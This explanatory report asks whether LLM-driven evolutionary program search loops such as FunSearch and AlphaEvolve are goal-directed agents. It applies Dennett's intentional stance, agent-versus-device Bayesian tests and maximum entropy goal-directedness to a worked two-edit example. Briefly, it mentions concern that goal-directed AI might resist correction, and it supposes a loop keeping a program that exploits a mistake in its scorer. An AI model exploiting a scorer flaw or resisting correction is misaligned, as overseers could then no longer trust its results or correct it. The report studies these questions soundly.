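# Are evolutionary program search loops agents? Formal tests of goal-directedness applied to a language-model proposer with a fixed scorer

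## What is a program search loop, and who or what in it could have a goal?

A program search loop is a system that improves code by trial and error. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, writes a changed version of an existing program. Other code runs the new version and scores it. The system stores the good versions, shows some of them to the model in the next round, and repeats the process for anywhere from a dozen to a million rounds. Researchers have used such loops to find new mathematical constructions and to speed up software that engineers had already tuned by hand.

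The people who build these systems usually call them agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) applies the term "evolutionary coding agent" to the whole assembly of task description, scoring code, stored programs, language models and search procedure. Engineers use the word "agent" to mean little more than software that works through many steps without supervision. Philosophers and AI safety researchers often reserve it for systems that have a goal. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about some outcome explains its behaviour. A program search loop clearly produces programs with high scores, but it is harder to say whether anything in it has a high score as its goal.

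### One round, step by step

The loop has four parts. The *proposer* is the language model that writes new candidate programs. Its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay frozen throughout the run. The *scorer* is fixed code that runs a candidate and returns a numerical score. The *archive* holds earlier programs with their scores, and the *selection rule* is the code that determines which candidates stay in it.

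*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced a loop called FunSearch. One of its test problems was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must be put in a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. FunSearch searches for a short function that gives every bin a priority, and each item goes into the bin with the highest priority. The search started from "best fit", a standard rule that picks the bin with the least remaining space that can still hold the item.

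A round begins with a draw from the archive. FunSearch picks two parent programs at random, with the odds tilted towards high scores. It groups programs that have identical scores on all test inputs into clusters, and it chooses cluster $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

The number $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high-scoring clusters. A cluster that scores $T$ higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent. $T$ shrinks as programs accumulate and then jumps back up, so periods of refinement alternate with periods of wider exploration. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

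Ordinary code then builds the prompt. It labels the weaker parent version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and adds the header of version 2. The proposer writes the body. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, uses longer prompts, which can include a description of the problem, the scores of earlier programs and an explicit instruction to improve the code. Its proposer usually outputs search-and-replace blocks, which ordinary code applies to the parent to produce a child program.

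Next the scorer runs the child. For bin packing, it runs the function on a set of generated packing problems and counts the bins the function uses. FunSearch throws out any program that crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid answer. In AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that a weak candidate fails early and uses little compute.

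The last step is to keep or discard the new program, and designs differ widely here. FunSearch stores every program that runs correctly and discards some later. It divides the archive into separate populations called islands, and every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a top program on a surviving island. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in a search run with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Its archive is a grid in which each cell holds one program of a particular kind, and a new program enters only if it passes the later tests and outscores the program already in its cell.

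According to *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), all existing systems repeat the same cycle of storing programs, selecting parents, generating new programs and evaluating them. The loop runs without human input until it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs. The user keeps the best program, which then runs without the loop. For instance, *EvoSignal* (2026) uses such a search to write control programs for traffic lights, and the chosen program runs at the junction without calling a language model.

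### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the loops of 2026

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line. The proposer was a fairly small code-writing model, and the published results took on the order of a million samples from it. Only four of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem reached 512 points.

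AlphaEvolve followed FunSearch in May 2025. It uses stronger models, works on entire files rather than a single function, and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. One of its results resembles the bin-packing example. Google's data centres have to assign incoming computing jobs to machines, and a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no further job can use. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a function that ranks machines for each job, with a simulator built on records of past workloads as the scorer. The best function it found is a few lines of arithmetic on processor and memory ratios. Engineers tested the function on newer data not used in the search, then deployed it across the company. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources.

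By 2026 such loops had become easy to obtain. In July, Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, who supply a starting program and a deterministic scorer (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Free versions such as OpenEvolve are cheap to run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to settle three open values in graph theory, at an estimated $15 to $30 per case tried. Many builders now mix models. For example, *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) used a strong model to write five starting programs and a faster, cheaper one to do the searching.

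A program search loop needs little machinery. The smallest recent example, described in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), is about 400 lines of Python. It keeps a single current champion rather than a population, and replaces it when a new program has a higher total score. Of fourteen proposals, eight replaced the champion, five did not score high enough, and one contained no usable code. The starting program had already beaten all ten records that the paper's title credits to the search. The loop raised the total score from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%.

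In most of these systems the proposer works only briefly, answering a single request for each candidate with no way to run code (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Some newer designs differ. *AgenticEvolve*, from the same paper, gives the proposer tools and a lasting conversation, and other groups train the proposer's weights during the search.

Some scorers aren't strictly fixed either. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs alongside approximate scorers that take less compute than the full scorer. Bhan and colleagues use a scorer that multiplies the main part of a program's reward by four if the program beats the best result so far, so the same program can receive a higher reward early in a run than late. A frozen proposer with a fixed scorer is still the standard case, and it is the simplest one for studying goals because only the archive changes during a run.

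### Four candidates for the agent

People sometimes propose fixed-scorer search as a way to get powerful optimization without an agent. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with goals of their own, which might resist correction or pursue those goals in ways nobody intended. In a program search loop, the target is written in a file that anyone can read and edit, and the language model only answers one prompt at a time. If neither the loop nor its proposer is an agent, the loop could produce results like the scheduling function with less of that risk. Otherwise, safety has to depend on something else, such as limits on what the programs can access.

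One answer is that the whole loop is the agent. This matches how the builders use the term, and it makes sense because the steady rise in scores comes from the whole system. The scorer alone changes nothing, and the archive stays the same unless new programs are added.

Another candidate is the proposer, the only part of the loop that writes anything new. Liang and colleagues contrast its edits with the random mutations of older evolutionary algorithms and call them "deliberate and semantically meaningful". If deliberateness is the mark of an agent, the proposer might be the agent and the rest of the loop, including the scorer, only its environment. But sensible-looking edits are weak evidence of a goal, since a model trained on a great deal of human code would produce them whether or not it had one.

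Perhaps neither is an agent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues come close to this view when they describe FunSearch's model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" that probably makes little use of information about the problem. The rest of the loop is a database, a scoring function and a rule for comparing numbers, and no part seems to pursue a goal. They were explaining why the search works and took no position on agency, so the "no agent" reading goes beyond what they said. It also fits FunSearch better than its successors, whose prompts can describe the problem at length.

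The remaining candidate for having a goal is the loop together with the people who built it and use it. A diagram by Novikov and colleagues assigns the question "What?" to the human and "How?" to AlphaEvolve. Answering "What?" takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months revising their problem set-ups before these led the search to valid solutions.

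People also step in between runs. After FunSearch found a program that raised a long-standing bound related to cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184, the researchers read the code, noticed an unexpected symmetry, and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. That search raised the bound to 2.2202. In Google's commercial service, Google provides the models, the program database and the prompt-building code, and the customer supplies the scorer, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

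### Three terms and a small example

Several formal tests are relevant to choosing between these candidates: the intentional stance, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the causal definition of agents, optimization power, and robustness to disturbance. They share a few terms.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The proposer has one in an exact sense, since its frozen weights fix a probability for every possible reply to a given prompt. *GraphIR* (2026), which applies program search to the design of neural networks, writes this as

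$$P_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}),$$

meaning that the next program $P_{t+1}$ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt. The whole loop has a policy too, although nobody wrote it down as one: given a task and a scorer, it returns some programs more often than others.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how strongly it is preferred. The scorer also gives numbers to programs, but it is a component of the loop whose code anyone can read, while a utility function, in the tests that use one, is a hypothesis about a system's behaviour. The presence of a scorer therefore doesn't establish that the loop, or the proposer, behaves as if it preferred what the scorer rewards. That hypothesis could be true of the loop and false of the proposer, or the reverse.

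An *intervention* is a change that an experimenter makes to one part of a system, leaving the other parts as they were, to see what happens. Pelleriti and colleagues built software that intervenes on recorded searches. It restores a run to its state just before a successful edit, then repeats the step with a different language model or prompt. The most important intervention for questions about goals is the *scorer swap*, which replaces the scorer with one that gives high scores to different programs.

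The *two-edit loop* is an invented example, small enough to work out by hand. It has only two types of edit, A and B. In each round, the proposer draws four edits independently, each of type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. The scorer rates all four, and the loop returns the one with the highest score.

If the scorer gives A edits 1 and B edits 0, the loop returns a B only when all four draws are B, which happens with probability $0.4^4 = 0.0256$. It returns an A with probability $1 - 0.4^4 = 0.974$. If the scores are reversed, the loop returns an A only when all four draws are A, so it returns a B with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.870$.

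| | Scorer prefers A | Scorer prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer draws A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Proposer draws B | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Loop returns A | 0.974 | 0.130 |
| Loop returns B | 0.026 | 0.870 |

The swap reverses the loop's output but doesn't change the proposer's drafts. The output also depends on the number of drafts. If the proposer draws the scorer's preferred type with probability $p$, then with $n$ drafts the loop returns that type with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The loop and the proposer behave identically when there is one draft, but with ten drafts, a loop whose scorer prefers B returns B 99.4% of the time, even though the proposer still drafts A more often.

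Where this report applies the formal tests to this example or to real loops without citing a study, the conclusions are derived from the tests' definitions, not from reported experiments.

The two-edit loop also has no archive and starts every round from the same prompt, so the scorer cannot affect what the proposer writes. In FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, replacing the scorer would gradually change which programs fill the prompts, and therefore what the proposer writes, even though its weights stayed the same.

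## Does treating the loop as if it wanted a high score help to predict it?

By 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict by following the program. A human opponent could still anticipate many of their moves by working out which move would be best. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this as the model for a general method of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and later for an account of what it is to have a goal.

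### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system. From the *physical stance*, an observer predicts what the system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but it is hopeless in practice for a computer, and people mostly use it when something breaks, such as when a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that every part works as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, and anyone with a chess program's code and enough patience can work out its next move by following the instructions.

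The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given the information it has received, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires. This assumes that the machine is well designed and works as designed, so the prediction fails wherever the design has a weakness. The same person can use the intentional stance to play against a chess computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

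In 1971 Dennett left open whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that to have them is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. Not everything meets this standard, according to Dennett. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this gives us no new predictions, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to fit. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

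### What the attribution earns

The natural way to treat a program search loop as an agent is to say that it wants a high score and that its archive is its information about what has worked so far. Some of the resulting predictions are as uninformative as those about the lectern. For example, the prediction that the best score will never fall holds in every round of Sander's small circle-packing loop, but only because one comparison in the code guarantees it.

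Predictions about the content of the winning program are more useful. AlphaEvolve, for example, searched for a rule to assign jobs to Google's machines. Someone who knew nothing about language models could reason that idle processors on a machine without free memory lower the score, and so expect the search to end with a function that avoids creating them. This reduces the number of plausible programs without identifying a single one, much as the intentional stance in chess usually leaves a handful of plausible moves out of many legal ones.

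Assuming that the loop wants a high score also often overestimates how well it will do. A prediction that FunSearch would find the 512-point cap set would have been wrong for all but four of its runs. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards, and for hard problems the revision is large. In those cases, the stance predicts the direction of the search much better than how far it will get.

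If the loop wants anything, it wants a high number from whatever scorer is in place, rather than fewer bins. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train; its states concern heat only because somebody connected it to a boiler. Similarly, the loop's selection rule compares numbers, and the scorer determines whether those numbers count bins or cap-set points. Suppose the scorer contains a mistake. If the loop wants a high number, it should keep a program that exploits the mistake, whereas if it wants fewer bins, it should discard that program. The first prediction is right because the selection rule uses only the number.

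The design stance, by contrast, offers little help with the proposer, because nobody can trace its billions of weights to a finished program. A correct attribution of a goal would therefore be very useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this point in *Agents and Devices* about the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system: a mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line.

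But a desire for a high score may not be the right goal to attribute to the proposer. In Sander's run, the prediction that the next program would beat the champion was correct for eight of fourteen proposals. Assuming that the proposer wants to write what a competent programmer would write leads to much the same predictions, and they don't depend on what the scorer rewards. In the two-edit loop, the proposer chooses A 60% of the time even when the scorer prefers B, so an observer who assumes it wants a high score and predicts B will be wrong more often than one who ignores the scorer and predicts A. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include scores and a request for improvement, so assuming a desire for a high score is more likely to help predict its proposals.

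### The code is short and anyone can read it

Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when predicting a system from the other stances is impractical and there is reason to think the system is well designed. For unfamiliar animals, that reason is natural selection. The same argument applies to the programs that survive selection in a search loop, so an observer can fairly treat them as if they wanted to pack bins well, but it doesn't apply to the process that selects them.

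The second condition is the bigger problem. Sander's loop is a short script, and a one-line summary, "draw many programs, score them, keep the best", is enough to predict that scores will rise and that the result will suit the scorer. Talk of wanting seems to add nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sharpens this objection in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* with what he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so the idea of seeking food unifies facts that nothing else does. In Sander's loop, a single mechanism, the comparison of scores, already unifies the facts.

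One reply is that short rules can take a great deal of computation to apply. Dennett (1991) illustrates this in *Real Patterns* with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a few sentences, yet one could in principle build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Predicting its next move from the rules would mean calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas predicting it as a chess player means looking for a good move. Likewise, someone who has the loop's source code still has to run it to find out which program it will produce, with a call to the language model for every candidate.

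This reply works when the alternative is to predict the loop by running its code line by line, but less well when the alternative is the one-line design summary, which takes as little effort to use as attributing a goal.

The better reply is that the intentional stance carries over from one loop to another, while Dennett's lower stances are more accurate but less portable. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other finger movements and sounds would have placed the same order. Similarly, a detailed design-stance account of FunSearch's islands has to be redone for OpenEvolve's grid and for Sander's single champion. The prediction "It will return something the scorer rates highly" applies to all three, and to a scorer that nobody has written yet.

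The two-edit loop allows a direct comparison. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Suppose the loop is run many times, half under each scorer, and an observer knows which scorer is in place. A plain list of results takes one bit per run. A description that assigns probability $p$ to a result can encode that result in $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so better predictions make the record shorter.

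| Description of the loop | Bits per run, scorer prefers A | Bits per run, scorer prefers B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every result | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Returns A, 95% of the time" | 0.18 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| "Returns the preferred edit, 95% of the time" | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| "Draws four edits, 60% of them A, and keeps the best" | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The goal description shortens the record by 60%, so the pattern is real by Dennett's standard. The design description saves another 0.04 bits per run because it also predicts the loop's errors, which are five times as common when the scorer ranks B above A. However, it requires two extra facts, the number of drafts and the proposer's 60% chance of proposing A. If stating these facts took ten bits, the savings would offset them after about 250 runs. With fewer runs, or when the loop's settings are unknown, the observer does better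 with the goal description.

The objection is correct that the design stance can predict a loop with known parts as well as the intentional stance can, but the intentional description may still be useful.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave the design stance aside and compare two kinds of explanation for a sequence of outputs $y$ given inputs $x$. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and usually picks the action that serves it best, with some rate of error. Each kind is a weighted mixture of many specific hypotheses, and the mixture gives the observed outputs a probability, $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

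$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The experiment used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, while the candidate devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the result favoured an agent over a device by about 940 to one. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the result strongly favoured a device, even though people might describe a wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, because no simple reaction rule would have got it there. Inefficiency alone therefore does not rule out a goal, which matters for program search because most candidate programs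 do not lead to improvements.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a program search loop, but a small version is easy to do by hand. Suppose the agent hypothesis is that the loop returns whichever edit scores highest 95% of the time, and the device hypothesis is that it returns edit A 95% of the time. As long as A scores highest, both hypotheses give every result the same probability, so no number of runs would change the odds between them.

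If the scorer is replaced with one that prefers B, then B has probability 0.95 under the agent hypothesis and 0.05 under the device hypothesis, so each B the loop returns multiplies the odds in favour of the agent hypothesis by 19. Five runs that all return B favour the agent hypothesis by $19^5$, or about 2.5 million to one. The actual two-edit loop returns five Bs in a row about half the time. In another 37% of cases it returns four Bs and one A, which still favours the agent hypothesis by $19^3$, or 6,859 to one.

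The proposer's drafts in the same five runs support the opposite conclusion. The fair comparison is between "drafts the preferred edit 60% of the time" and "drafts A 60% of the time". On average, the twenty drafts contain twelve As and eight Bs, which favours the device by $1.5^4$, or about five to one. With more drafts, this ratio would grow without limit.

### What the odds leave out

The odds of 2.5 million to one favour the agent model over a weak alternative. A device with two instructions, "return A under the first scorer" and "return B under the second", would have predicted the results just as well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this as the first of two objections to tests that equate agency with a short description in terms of a goal. When a system has very few possible behaviours, every description of it is already short, and a goal can't shorten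 it. With two scorers and two edits, there are only four deterministic rules, and two bits are enough to specify any of them.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler ratio that has the same problem here. The ratio is how much more likely a policy is to arise from choosing a reward function at random and solving for it than from choosing a policy at random. In the two-edit loop, all four rules arise equally often either way, so the ratio is one for each. The paper's own experiments used environments with ten states, in which actions affected what was possible later. There, a classifier could detect differences between the two kinds of policy, chiefly that policies chosen at random more often took actions that left them in the same state.

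Real loops can make many more types of edit than the toy example. With a hundred types and one scorer favouring each, a table listing the edit for each scorer would take about 660 bits, while the instruction "return the preferred edit" would stay the same length. Kenton and colleagues' first objection therefore counts against the toy example much more than against FunSearch.

A device is harder to dismiss if, instead of storing a table, it compares the scores and returns the edit with the highest. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if any computable rule can count as a device, then some devices contain an interpreter that works out what an agent would do and does it. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits to describe, the evidence can never favour the agent by more than $2^c$ to one. Odds of 2.5 million to one correspond to about 21 bits, which is not much code. Orseau and colleagues suggest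 penalising devices for computing time as well as length, but comparing a few numbers takes almost no time. This is the source-code objection in mathematical form. The swap rules out a fixed habit of returning A, but it can't show whether the loop wants the highest score or is just built to return it.

Kenton and colleagues also object that these tests consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, and a goal of stopping the water would describe it very well. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Many parts of program search resemble the rock. AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling function suits Google's data centres, and it would rank machines the same way if Google's priorities changed. If a loop has only ever had one scorer, its record alone can't distinguish it from the rock. Swapping the scorer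 would supply the missing evidence, and Kenton and colleagues base their own causal definition of agents on such changes.

### Many valid interpretations

Dennett accepts that a system can have more than one correct interpretation. In *Real Patterns* he describes two observers who attribute different beliefs to the same woman and disagree about some of what she will do. Both do well by betting on their predictions, and no deeper fact decides between them. FunSearch can also be interpreted in more than one way. One observer might say that it wants high scores and treat its leaning towards shorter programs as noise, while another might say that it wants programs that are both short and high-scoring.

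*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024, revised 2025) makes this plurality precise. It studies "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat something as an agent while staying neutral on whether it truly is one. The paper describes a system only by its external behaviour, the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs, and pairs it with an imagined environment that includes a success signal. If no other behaviour would make success more likely, the environment and its signal together count as a permissible attribution of beliefs and a goal. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

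Every system has at least one permissible attribution, and generally many of very different kinds. For any deterministic system, there is even a goal that only its actual behaviour serves best, because the slightest departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. This generalises the example of the lectern, to which one can attribute a desire to stay put. If an engineer fixed all the random numbers in a loop so that each run went the same way, the theorem would supply such a goal for the loop, for the proposer and for the archive.

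The results are less obvious for less artificial goals. If success means returning the preferred edit in a single round, the two-edit loop doesn't qualify as optimal, because it sometimes returns the wrong edit. But McGregor and colleagues define success as happening at least once over an unlimited future. If every round offers a new chance, both the loop and the proposer qualify, because each is certain to produce the preferred edit eventually.

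Their treatment of limited rationality gives a more sensible answer. Under it, a system only has to do as well as any other in a restricted class, which can represent limits on memory or other resources. Among all rules that pick one of four drafts from this proposer, none beats returning the draft with the highest score. Relative to that class, the loop can count as wanting the preferred edit, even with only one chance. The proposer can't if its class includes systems that always write the preferred edit. But someone has to choose the class, and a class containing only this proposer would make it optimal for any goal.

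In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether agents and non-agents can in principle be distinguished in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. If every behaviour is optimal for something, being optimal for something can't distinguish agents from non-agents. This is a serious problem for classifying a system as an "agent" or a "device", but much less of a problem for comparing two stated goals, or a goal with a stated rule, which is all that the scorer swap requires. McGregor and colleagues' framework identifies which attributions are permissible but doesn't rank them by usefulness, which they call a crucial gap. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) offers one way to fill it, by scoring each candidate utility function on how well it predicts what the system does.

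## How goal-directed are the loop and its proposer when measured in numbers?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness turns Dennett's standard of predictive success into a calculation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better than a random guess by assuming it is optimizing that function. The result is a number, so we can compare the loop and its proposer directly.

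### How the measure works

The paper's running example is a mouse on a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer first chooses a decision (which way the mouse goes), a target (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function of the target, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

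Next, the observer works out what a system with that utility function would do. Agents differ in skill, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could attain. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that still attains it. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision $d$ made after an observation $s$, these policies all have the form

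$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, E[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, E[U \mid d', s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how rational the policy is. The policy is uniformly random when $\beta$ is zero, nearly always takes the best option when $\beta$ is large, and favours the worst when $\beta$ is negative.

The observer then picks the $\beta$ whose policy assigns the highest average log probability to the system's actual choices. For the mouse, this is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese and an average log probability of −0.50. A uniform guess between left and right gets $\ln(1/2)$, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

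The general formula covers any number of decisions:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random policies, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. If the utility function is unknown, the observer can take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

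MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between zero and the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of options. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy gets the maximum. Multiplying every utility by a nonzero number or shifting them all by a constant leaves the score unchanged, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the always-successful mouse's predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018, making it look more goal-directed. If a system's decisions have no causal influence on a utility function, its score for that function is zero.

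### The two-edit loop

For the two-edit loop, let the utility be 1 for the edit that the scorer prefers and 0 for the other. With two options, some value of $\beta$ reproduces any probability exactly, so a system that produces the preferred edit with probability $p$ scores

$$\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

When the scorer prefers A, a single proposal has $p = 0.6$ and scores 0.02 nats, while the returned edit has $p = 0.974$ and scores 0.57 nats. The scores measure evidence for a goal over coin-flipping, so about 29 separate proposals would give as much evidence as one returned edit.

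Part of the loop's score of 0.57 comes from the proposer's existing tendency to write A. Without that tendency, the proposer would draw A and B equally often and score exactly 0, but the loop would still return the preferred edit 93.75% of the time and score 0.46. On this measure, a system can be strongly goal-directed even if the only part that writes edits is not goal-directed.

| Score in nats (maximum 0.69) | Scorer prefers A | Scorer prefers B | Scorer varies, half of each |
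|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Returned edit | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| One proposal, proposer draws equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returned edit, proposer draws equally | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The second column shows the effect of a scorer swap. The loop's score drops to 0.31 because its proposer now favours the wrong edit. The proposer's score stays at 0.02, although it now produces the preferred edit less than half the time. MEG has no sign, so working against a goal counts as much as working for it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently bad results are as unlikely to be an accident as consistently good ones. Their signed version, which is negative for any policy that does worse than random, would give the proposer −0.02 after the swap.

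In the third column, the scorer is instead part of the situation, like the position of the cheese. The scorer prefers A in half the rounds and B in the rest, and a single $\beta$ has to fit both cases. The proposer writes the preferred edit exactly half the time overall, so its score falls from 0.02 to zero. The earlier score therefore came only from a bias that happened to suit the first scorer. The loop returns the preferred edit in 92% of rounds and scores 0.42.

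The same method can measure the selection rule alone. The rule decides which of the four drafts to return, so its maximum score is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. It scores 0.55 when the scorer prefers A and 0.76 when the scorer prefers B. The second score is higher because fewer drafts are then of the preferred type, so a random pick would find one less often. The selection rule, which is a few lines of code that compare numbers, thus scores about as high as the whole loop, or higher, depending on the scorer.

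Some real loops show a similar gap between drafts and results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for code that sets what a learning program observes and what it is rewarded for. On two gridworld tasks, programs trained with independent samples from the language model succeeded 2.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, against 97% and 76% with the best code from the loop. Comparing an average sample with a selected best favors the loop, but even the best of 30 samples fell far short. The gap may be small on other problems. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), baselines that generate programs without any selection by score perform competitively with full evolutionary systems.

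### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff squares between them. A wind pushes it one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

To find the score over many steps, the algorithm starts with a trial value of $\beta$ and works backwards from the last decision to find the policy for that value. It raises $\beta$ if the real agent gets more utility than this policy, lowers it if the agent gets less, and repeats until the two are equal. For unknown goals, the algorithm also trains a small neural network to represent the utility function.

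The first experiment used agents that take the best action except on a fixed share of moves, which are random. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 nats with 10% random moves, fell to 0.20 at 50%, and was close to zero from 70% upwards. The scores for a learned utility function also fell, from 26.1 to about 0.1.

The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large for an agent that nearly always takes the best action for the environment's reward. A likely reason is that in MEG's policies, mistakes are rarer the more utility they lose, whereas these agents are as likely to step off the cliff at random as to take a harmless detour. A learned utility function can partly make up for this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty than the environment does.

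In the second experiment, the agents were always optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the environment's reward | Score for a learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies achieve it. The overall fall in the score supports this, despite a slight rise between three squares and four. The learned scores stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the real reward does. With one square, the learned score is below the known one, which can happen because training a neural network may miss the best utility function, and the method guarantees only a lower bound.

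### From two edits to real programs

A real loop seems to come with an explicit utility function. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) gives the goal of such a loop as maximizing a fitness function over the space of executable programs. But the denominator in the formula for $\pi_\beta$ sums over all the options, which here are all possible programs, and nobody can run them all to find their scores. MacDermott and colleagues list this kind of intractability among the limits of MEG, along with the need to try out different policies in the system's environment.

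If the proposer reasons before answering, the probabilities it assigns to its replies can give a misleading estimate of its policy. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that once a model had finished reasoning about its next move in a gridworld, it gave that move a probability close to 1. They instead ran the model repeatedly and counted its moves. Estimating the policy of a proposer that reasons would likewise require many samples from each prompt.

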